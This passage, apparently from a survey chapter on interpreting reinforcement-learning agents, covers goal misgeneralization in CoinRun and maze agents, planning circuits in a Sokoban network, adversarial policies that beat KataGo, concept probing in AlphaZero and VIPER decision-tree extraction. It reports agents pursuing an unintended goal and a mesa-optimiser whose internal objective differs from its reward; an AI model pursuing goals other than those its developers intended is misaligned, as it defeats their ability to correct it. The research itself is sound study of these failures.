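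Some methods are meant to reduce this dependence on a developer's imagination. Armstrong and colleagues ran their company's algorithm, ACE, on 50 levels with moved coins but no rewards. It produced two candidate goals, the coin and the right-hand end, and a person chose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13%. Without the person's choice, an agent trained on both goals at once reached 65.42%. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to build on, and it still required levels where the coin had moved.

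*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) instead changes which levels the agent trains on. A level's regret is the best possible return minus the return the agent gets. An agent that always runs to the corner of a maze has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else. The paper's methods store high-regret levels and train the agent on them more often, so a rare level that exposes the wrong goal comes up repeatedly.

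The researchers also prove that ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Training never finds exactly the best policy, only one within some margin of it. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than this margin, such a policy can count as good enough. In the CoinRun calculation above, the agent that always runs right loses 0.9%, so training that stops within 1% of the best score might produce that agent. A policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't fail this way, as long as training could have included the new levels.

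In experiments with three small maze games, ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless enough levels distinguished it from the intended one. This took about 10% of levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a safe rule of thumb. In a game where cheese is usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels distinguished the goals.

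But the methods have to estimate the best possible return, and their estimates can be badly wrong. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, one method did worse than ordinary training. Given the exact best return, the same method succeeded in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. If no such level ever comes up, the method needs a way to create one, and the reward on that level has to be correct.

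Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict an agent's goals from its training history, without reading its weights. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Most were trained on one object and then another. The researchers then had each agent choose between objects in 276 pairs. The choices were consistent enough that, by giving each object a single score for each agent, they could predict which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

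Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents often stayed attracted to features of their first target after training on the second. Brown and Young built a model, with only a few variables, of how these attractions change during training. It predicted the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. The persistence of early goals is the most worrying result for repairs, because a developer who retrains a faulty agent on the right goal may leave some of the old one in place. The developer would need to test the agent in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

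## How a Sokoban-playing network plans its moves

Hilton and colleagues could show what the CoinRun agent detected on the screen, but not where it was heading. In an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers can read the planned route many moves ahead and change it. They have also used the network's weights to trace how it builds the route.

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with four boxes and four targets. The player has to get every box onto a target by moving up, down, left or right, which pushes any box in the way if the square behind it is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

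The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Training rewards it for pushing boxes onto targets and for finishing a level, with a small penalty for every step. Unlike some game-playing programs, the DRC has no search procedure written by programmers and no built-in model of what its moves will do, so it has to learn any planning it does through training.

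The network's memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number per square. To update a square, a layer combines the values on that square and its eight neighbours using small tables of weights called kernels, which are the same for every square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, in passes called ticks. The memory then carries over to the next move.

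Guez and colleagues noticed that the agent plays better if it has to stand still at first. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found that six such "thinking steps" raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. A planner would benefit from extra steps, but so might a network that relies on complicated rules of thumb.

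### Arrows on the board

To find out which it was, Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan in the memory of a DRC that solved 97.3% of new levels (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They guessed that the network stores two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the next box will leave it. Each can also be "never".

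They trained linear probes to recover these facts from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. The table gives F1 scores for the best layer, averaged over the five possible answers. F1 combines how often a probe's answer is right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the probe sees | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
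|---|---|---|
| One square of the memory | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3×3 squares of the memory | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3×3 squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square comparison is a weak test, because an empty floor square gives no information about the boxes around it. The 3×3 comparison is fairer, and probes of the memory still do much better. A one-square probe has only 160 parameters, which is too few to solve the puzzle by itself.

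Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of future moves, such as "left in one move, up in two moves". Probes for these moves could use all of a layer's memory, yet they did only slightly better than probes given the board. The plan seems to be closer to a set of directions attached to squares on the board than to a list of moves.

While the agent stood still for five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what it went on to do. In one level, the first tick produced a short route that pushed a box down into a corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way. Over the next few ticks, a longer, workable route replaced it. The arrows often grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, a method computer scientists call bidirectional search.

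Hand-built levels tested this account through behaviour alone. Each had a box next to a target at the entrance of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target earns a quick reward but blocks the corridor. If the plan has to grow back from the far end before the agent can rule out this mistake, the agent should need more time when the corridor is longer. It needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three when it was 14 squares long.

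### Changing the route

A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. For each possible answer k, such as "up" or "never", a probe has learned a vector of 32 weights. Adding it to the memory at a square,

new activations = old activations + w_k

should write that answer into the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. They wrote "never" along the short route and one arrow at the start of the long route, and counted a success if the agent solved the level the long way. Random vectors of similar size served as a control.

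| Layer edited | Long walk, probe vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long push, probe vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the walking levels, the success rates of different sets of random control vectors had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points, so some random edits worked quite well. Probe vectors were far more reliable, and the arrows the probes decoded after an edit usually showed the new route.

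The same technique also helped the agent in another 200 corridor levels, which it never solved without thinking steps. Adding an arrow or two let it solve many of them. But the researchers had to know the right move to draw the arrow, so this tests the explanation more than it fixes the agent.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they tried to change single moves on difficult standard levels. Edits made with their box probe had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they counted success as being able to send the box in any of the three other directions, because many of the failed edits would have left a box stuck. Edits to the agent's own steps worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% on the more generous count. Results on the hand-built levels had therefore overstated how well people could control the agent through its planned steps.

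### The channels behind the probes

A probe combines 32 channels, so it shows little about what each one does. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the DRC from the 2024 study and found that many hold one kind of arrow each. For example, a strong activation on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will be pushed right.

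Of the 96 channels, 59 were classed as path channels: 20 for box moves, 10 for the agent's moves and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight relayed the next action, eight mostly marked targets, and 21 had no clear meaning. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover the moves after that. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions at different times.

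To check the classification, the researchers erased the information that chosen channels carried over from earlier steps, while still letting them respond to the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

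Writing directly to these channels controlled the agent better than using the 2024 probes. Success rose from 82.5% to 86.3% for box moves and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's own moves. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. For the agent's own moves, at least, an accurate probe was a poor guide to what the network uses.

### Extending a plan by hand

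Once the researchers knew which channels held the arrows, they could look at the kernels connecting them. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these work. Take a row of five squares, A to E, with a box on A and a target on E. The "box right" channel should end up active on A, B, C and D. Suppose that at each update

new value = old value + 0.8·(left neighbour + right neighbour) + signal from the board

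with a maximum of 1. The box activates its own square, A, where a push to the right would begin. The target activates D, because a push to the right from there would deliver the box.

| "Box right" channel | A (box) | B | C | D | E (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one update | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

One update completes the route: B gets its activation from A, extending the plan forwards, and C gets its activation from D, extending it backwards. Activation would also spread from D to E, but the target sends a signal of −0.8 to its own square, which cancels this activation.

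Now suppose a wall on C holds the channel there at −2, and the box could also go down from A, with an activation of 0.7 in the "box down" channel.

| | "Right" on A | "Right" on B | "Down" on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| After one update | 1 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| After two updates | 0.36 | −1.6 | 0.7 |

The negative value has spread from the wall back to the box, and "down" is now stronger than "right". In the real network, channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so the stronger one soon suppresses the weaker. The network uses the same kernels to extend a plan and to back out of a dead end.

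The real kernels also include weaker ones for turning corners, so a route tends to run straight until something blocks it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested both ways the network removes a branch. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. Making the negative values beside a failing route positive stopped the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels and 48.9% for the short-range ones. In one large level, the edited network's plan went through a wall.

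Four more networks trained from different random seeds developed similar channels and kernels, whereas the maze agents' preferences could change with the seed.

### Whether this counts as search

The papers disagree about whether to call the process search. Bush and colleagues describe it as a learned search. In 2024, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the strict sense of generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They found no activations that represented the value of a plan.

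The 2025 analysis explains much of the disagreement. The network does hold competing routes and choose between them, but it chooses by the strength of activations, which doesn't measure how good a route is. Every step reduces the reward, yet the activations don't get weaker for longer routes. The network usually chooses short routes because they join up first.

The researchers tested an odd prediction of this account by giving the network two incomplete plans for the same box, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer plan. When the longer plan was missing three squares and the shorter plan two, it chose the shorter one.

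Taufeeque and colleagues therefore call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They also note that the agent's internal measure of a good plan differs from the reward, though the difference is harmless in this case. This finding is more specific than any from the CoinRun agent, where the coin feature did not indicate that the agent would ignore the coin. However, the Sokoban agent already pushed boxes onto targets as intended, so the method has not been tested on an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

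### Pacing and larger boards

The agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, which looks like a bug because every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues examined 13,702 of these cycles in their 2024 paper and found that most began in the first five steps of a level. The agent's plan was worse at the start of a cycle than at similar moments outside cycles, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68%, but it then improved faster.

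The agent seems to pace because this gives the network time to compute. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the cycle, for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels. A developer who penalised pacing might have taken away computation that the agent needed.

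They also trained versions that could choose to wait, with a smaller penalty than for moving. These agents replaced much of their pacing with waiting, so the diagnosis was probably right, but the share of levels they solved fell from 70% to 60%.

Larger boards gave a clearer benefit. The last part of the DRC has about 800,000 parameters and accepts only boards of the size used in training, 10 by 10 including the outer walls. Because the researchers knew where the network stored its next action, they could replace this part with a 135-parameter readout that works on boards of any size. The readout chose the same move as the original part 77.9% of the time. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 squares in both directions. That rate is low, but the agent also solved fewer than half of the ordinary-sized levels in the same collection (221 of 486).

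It also failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16, however long it waited. The 2025 analysis suggests that it failed because a plan's activations faded after about 10 to 15 squares on large boards. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags on boards up to 25 by 25, and a level with a dead end on boards up to 40 by 40. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 board as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

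This comes close to a full debugging cycle, since the researchers found the cause of a failure and used it to choose a repair that needed no retraining. Their testing of the repair is weaker. They demonstrated it on two kinds of hand-built level, but a developer would also want to know whether the scaled network still solves ordinary levels. They didn't compare the repair with training on larger boards, which is an obvious alternative.

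The explanation has helped less on ordinary boards. The 2024 network solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels. The simplest way to improve on that is to let it wait before moving, which Guez and colleagues discovered without examining the network's internals. Researchers could in principle use the plan to spot mistakes early, since the box probe predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead, but none of the three papers measures how many failures this would catch.

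The explanation is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Sometimes a tiny change, such as moving the agent by one square, alters the chosen route for no reason they could find.

### Why it worked here, and attempts on other agents

The DRC has 1.29 million parameters, most of them in the final part, which the 135-parameter readout could largely replace. Its memory lines up with the board, apart from shifts of a square or two, so a researcher can display a channel as a map and see what it marks. The same kernels apply to every square, so understanding one of them explains a step of the plan anywhere on the board. The researchers also knew the rules of Sokoban, so they knew what a plan should contain before they trained any probes, whereas they would have had to guess with a robot or a language model.

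The board-shaped memory may matter more than the repeated computation. Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in a network that also keeps the layout of the board but has no memory between moves. It has 24 blocks, and its plan improved from one block to the next. The researchers have only preliminary results for a second game, a small version of Pac-Man, and they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

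Among larger networks, the closest comparison is with those that play chess. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that one such network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. This shows that the network uses information about future moves, but doesn't explain how its weights construct a plan.

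Most of the evidence for planning in language models still comes from probing. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found activations from which probes could predict later output in three families of models, and these activations were more common in larger models. Changing them altered the output in some models but not others, and a strong probe result did not guarantee an effect. Similarly, being able to read the agent's steps in Sokoban did not guarantee being able to control them.

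Probes for longer plans can also mislead if they predict one move after another, because they can guess the later moves from the earlier ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this in a navigation task by making the probe output the whole route at once.

AI systems may eventually do some of this work. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the findings of Bush and colleagues into separate claims, one of which is that the plan grows from both ends. Researchers could use these claims to score an AI system's attempt to rediscover the findings. But Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, still described research on the internal mechanisms of sequential decisions as limited to toy environments or static settings.

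## Board-game programs stronger than any human

The researchers who read the Sokoban network's plans already knew what a plan should contain. But when a program plays better than any human, people can't always tell whether an odd move is a blunder or a good idea they haven't understood. KataGo, which plays Go, has a weakness that a beginner can understand but that repeated retraining hasn't removed. AlphaZero, which plays chess and other games, seems to use ideas that even grandmasters have to learn.

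### The loop that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

KataGo combines a neural network, which learned by playing against itself (self-play), with a search procedure that programmers wrote. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses both to explore what might follow. At 4,096 visits, which means the search examines roughly that many positions before each move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

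In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers prevented this with a simple rule, then trained a new adversary against the protected version. The new adversary found a different way to win.

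The adversary begins by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a loop. The adversary then slowly encircles the loop from outside and captures it. Someone who has played for a few months might spot the danger in time, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

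| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. More search helps but is impractical as a fix, because 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Another researcher, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never trained against.

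Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody before them had exploited this weakness. They found it by training an opponent to look for failures, without first explaining anything inside the network.

### Three repairs and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began using hand-picked loop positions to start about 0.08% of the program's self-play games. By the following May, the original adversary lost all 400 test games against a retrained network that used search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops.

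In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked newer KataGo networks that had received more of this training, and tried two other defenses. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board in one step. They trained this network from scratch by self-play, and it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

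| Repair | New attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on loop positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on loop positions | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on loop positions, newer network | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Loop, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
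| Nine rounds of attack and training | Loop, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a loop, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing.

The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, one new adversary did well at 512 visits but hardly ever won at 4,096, where the original adversary had won 97% of games against the unrepaired program. Training a defence against any particular attack also took little compute. But the new loops differed from the old ones mainly in size, location and the stones inside them. People find all of them about equally easy to handle, whereas the retrained networks did not reliably generalise from one kind to another.

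Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work, but this is difficult because producing the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence in their nine rounds. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of relying on self-play.

The transformer had the same weakness as the convolutional networks. Even the original adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. This counts against Wu's popular suggestion that convolutional networks are vulnerable because they learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and the rule fails on large groups. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Tseng and colleagues combined the convolutional and transformer designs. They reported that the resulting network coped better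 with loop positions but remained vulnerable.

### Looking for the cause inside the network

Wu also proposed, more specifically, that the network counts a loop's liberties more than once. Suppose a group has two liberties, and the network adds them up by passing a running total from stone to stone. In a straight chain, the total stops at 2 when it reaches the end. In a loop, it returns to the starting point, and if nothing marks where the count began, the same two liberties raise it to 4 on the second lap and 6 on the third. A group close to capture then appears very safe. KataGo also receives liberty counts as input, so if this explanation is right, later layers must be overriding correct information.

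To find where the misjudgement happens, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the loop but left the best move and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. In layer 26 of about 40, a few channels changed across the whole board. These channels did not stand out when the loop was already broken in both positions, but they did when the researchers compared the original network with one trained on loop positions.

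These comparisons are well controlled, but they show only that the channels respond to loops. Wang and colleagues did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo stopped blundering. The original and retrained networks already differed noticeably around layer 21, and the researchers caution that the layer 26 channels "may not be the root cause". As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have located the cause or fully repaired the weakness.

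With convolution ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays itself rarely faces an opponent that builds loops on purpose, so training may not correct a bad rule for judging loops. This might explain why the fault arose, but a developer still wouldn't know which weights to change.

Developers who add training data have to guess which loops to include, and each new adversary found loops that the data had not covered. If they knew which computation was wrong, they could test it on automatically generated loops of every size, without training a new adversary each time, and might be able to correct it for all loops at once.

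KataGo already handles another weakness this way. Go networks often misjudge ladders, which are long chases across the board, so Wu added ordinary code that works out whether a ladder succeeds and gives the network the answer. This code covers ladders in general because it doesn't have to learn them from examples. A developer could try to handle loops similarly without understanding the network's internals, since the symptom is already clear. None of the three repairs did so. Even locating the cause might not be enough to fix the problem. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can confirm a mechanism experimentally and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably.

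### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

People can explain KataGo's fault in a sentence because they understand loops, and the network apparently has no equivalent concept. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero may have concepts that people lack. Like KataGo, it combines a network with search, and it learned chess by playing itself, without any human games. Nothing in its training required it to represent the game as people do.

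McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether human concepts could nevertheless be read from its activations. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that calculates scores for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained linear probes at every layer and at many stages of training:

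predicted value = w·z + b

Here z contains the layer's 16,384 activations, and w and b are the probe's parameters. A penalty on large weights kept most of w at zero, so the probe had to rely on a small part of the layer. The researchers measured accuracy on new positions with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random targets.

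Probes could read many concepts from AlphaZero's network by about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes in the middle of the network predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, began to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became predictive from 32,000 steps.

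Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, described a similar order after reviewing games between successive versions. The version at 16,000 steps misjudged material, the one at 32,000 had largely overcome this, and the one at 64,000 handled king safety better. He had not yet seen the probe results, so the agreement is good evidence that the probes track something relevant to play.

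A developer could dismiss some of the probes' errors as noise and miss a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. In 12 of the positions where the two scores disagreed most, the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish can leave such captures to its search, but AlphaZero's network has to predict some of them.

McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show only correlation, and they did not change the activations to test whether the network uses these concepts. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) does measure how parts of an eight-layer chess network affect its output, in positions with knight forks, where a knight attacks two pieces at once. At higher skill levels, the parts with the most effect were deeper in the network.

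Like concept bottlenecks, probes also depend on people to supply the concepts, so they can't reveal an idea that nobody has named.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, therefore started from AlphaZero's choices instead of a list of human concepts. When its search prefers one sequence of moves to another, they assume that some concept distinguishes the two. They look for a direction v in the activations that satisfies

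v·z(chosen, t) ≥ v·z(rejected, t)

at every step t of the two sequences, and that uses as few activations as possible. Suppose that a layer has only two activations. In the chosen sequence they are (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and in the rejected one (1, 1) and then (2, 2). The direction v = (1, 0) gives scores of 3 and 4 against 1 and 2, so it separates the sequences using only the first activation. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero is trying to avoid, such as losing a piece.

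To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. To check whether each concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated it, then tested whether that version chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

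A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's vector v from activation patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's own games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Passing it suggests that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but doesn't prove that no person has thought of it.

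Four grandmasters, including Kramnik, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
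| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four players improved, by 22 percentage points on average. However, each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per test, so the gains amount to about five, three, two and one extra puzzles solved. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second test.

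Individual puzzles show more clearly what the players learned. In one, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black is likely to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, and in one variation this lets White sacrifice the queen successfully. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, and called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing the solution. The player's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four puzzles.

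Another concept involved gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one. The concept conflicted with king safety, which chess players learn early to prioritize. Schut and colleagues think that the concept may be inherently difficult, or that players need more examples to learn it.

### When the reader lacks the concept

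An explanation has to use concepts that its reader has or can acquire. McGrath and colleagues' probes describe AlphaZero in the existing vocabulary of chess, so they leave out whatever that vocabulary can't express. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching with example puzzles, and chose people who could generalise from a few. They could partly describe a new concept by linking it to familiar ones, such as space or recapturing a piece, but these links did not define it. An ordinary club player might learn nothing from the same puzzles, even though the puzzles are just as faithful to the network.

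On a pessimistic reading, the grandmasters succeeded because the researchers had picked the concepts most likely to be learnable, so the result is little evidence that people could learn the rest of what AlphaZero knows. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports a similar concern from the physicist Mario Krenn, who expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand and calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science". Access to a superhuman program may not improve people's play much either. In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), the competitive Go player TuesdayBornWhale disputes a 2023 study that found that human experts had improved thanks to Go programs, arguing that the study's own data suggest a minimal effect.

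More hopefully, people may be able to extend their concepts, and the form of an explanation may make a difference. Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the grandmaster study, wants to use teaching methods to pass on at least part of the knowledge in networks. Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break solutions into manageable pieces. In an interview Lantz published in *go lives*, the speaker says KataGo was immediately more useful for learning than earlier programs because it estimates the score in points, which is how people judge a game of Go. The earlier programs gave only a chance of winning.

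The grandmasters' results make the hopeful reading plausible for chess, where a player can practise an idea on puzzles and compare each answer with a strong program's. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of these puzzles.

Teaching a concept successfully doesn't show that the concept is sound. Schut and colleagues' teaching filter selects concepts by agreement with AlphaZero, and a mistake can be as teachable as an insight. If researchers applied the same method to KataGo, they might mistake the program's misjudgement of loops for advanced knowledge. To catch the error, they would need a test that doesn't rely on KataGo's evaluation, such as playing out the position against an opponent trained to exploit KataGo.

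## Replacing a network's policy with rules people can read

The grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's ideas from examples because nobody could write them down as rules. For simpler tasks, a program can sometimes write the rules by recording what a trained network does and building a decision tree that behaves in nearly the same way. A developer can then read the tree, test it, or use it in place of the network.

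### Training a tree to copy a network

The best-known method of this kind is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). The obvious way to copy a network is to record it playing and train a tree to predict its moves. But the tree will make some mistakes, and these lead to states that the network never visited, for which the tree has no examples. VIPER therefore lets the tree play:

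1. The current tree plays several games, and the program records every state. (In the first round, the network plays instead.)
2. The network labels each state with the action it would take there.
3. The program adds these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a training sample from all the examples, in which states where a wrong action would be costly appear more often.
5. A standard algorithm called CART builds a new tree from the sample.

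After a fixed number of rounds (80 for Atari Pong), VIPER keeps the best tree. Most of this procedure comes from an older algorithm, DAgger. VIPER's addition is the fourth step, which weights each state by

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

VIPER samples each state in proportion to the state's value minus the action-value of the worst available action. If the network always takes the action with the highest action-value, this difference equals the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select clips. VIPER is then 13 times as likely to sample a state with an importance of 13 as one with an importance of 1.

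Bastani and colleagues use an imaginary corridor to show that counting a decision tree's disagreements with the network can favour the worse tree. The largest reward is down a side passage near the left end, a slightly smaller one is at the right end, and there is nothing at the left end itself. The network goes left and turns into the passage. A tree that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere along its route except at the turning, but earns nothing. A tree that always goes right earns nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the network almost everywhere.

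| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

In the first three tasks, both the tree and the network got the highest possible score. DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER. Even VIPER's trees are larger than necessary, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) reports that accepting any action the network rates almost as highly as its top-rated action greatly reduces the number of rules.

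The finished pole-balancing tree tests a single condition and runs without a network, but the network was useful for training it. When Bastani and colleagues tried an older method that trains a tree policy directly from experience, it reached only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 attempts.

The Atari Pong tree shows how a copy can differ from the original. Its inputs described the ball and the agent's own paddle but left out the opponent's. The network it copied took the whole screen as input, so that network may have relied on the opponent's paddle, like the deep agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested later. The tree could not have learned this shortcut. That helps anyone who uses the tree to play, but someone reading it to learn how the network worked would have missed the fault if the network had it.

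### A fault hidden by perfect scores

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a computer can prove properties of them. In their toy version of Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle at the bottom of the screen. The 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but tests cover only some of the possible starting positions and speeds.

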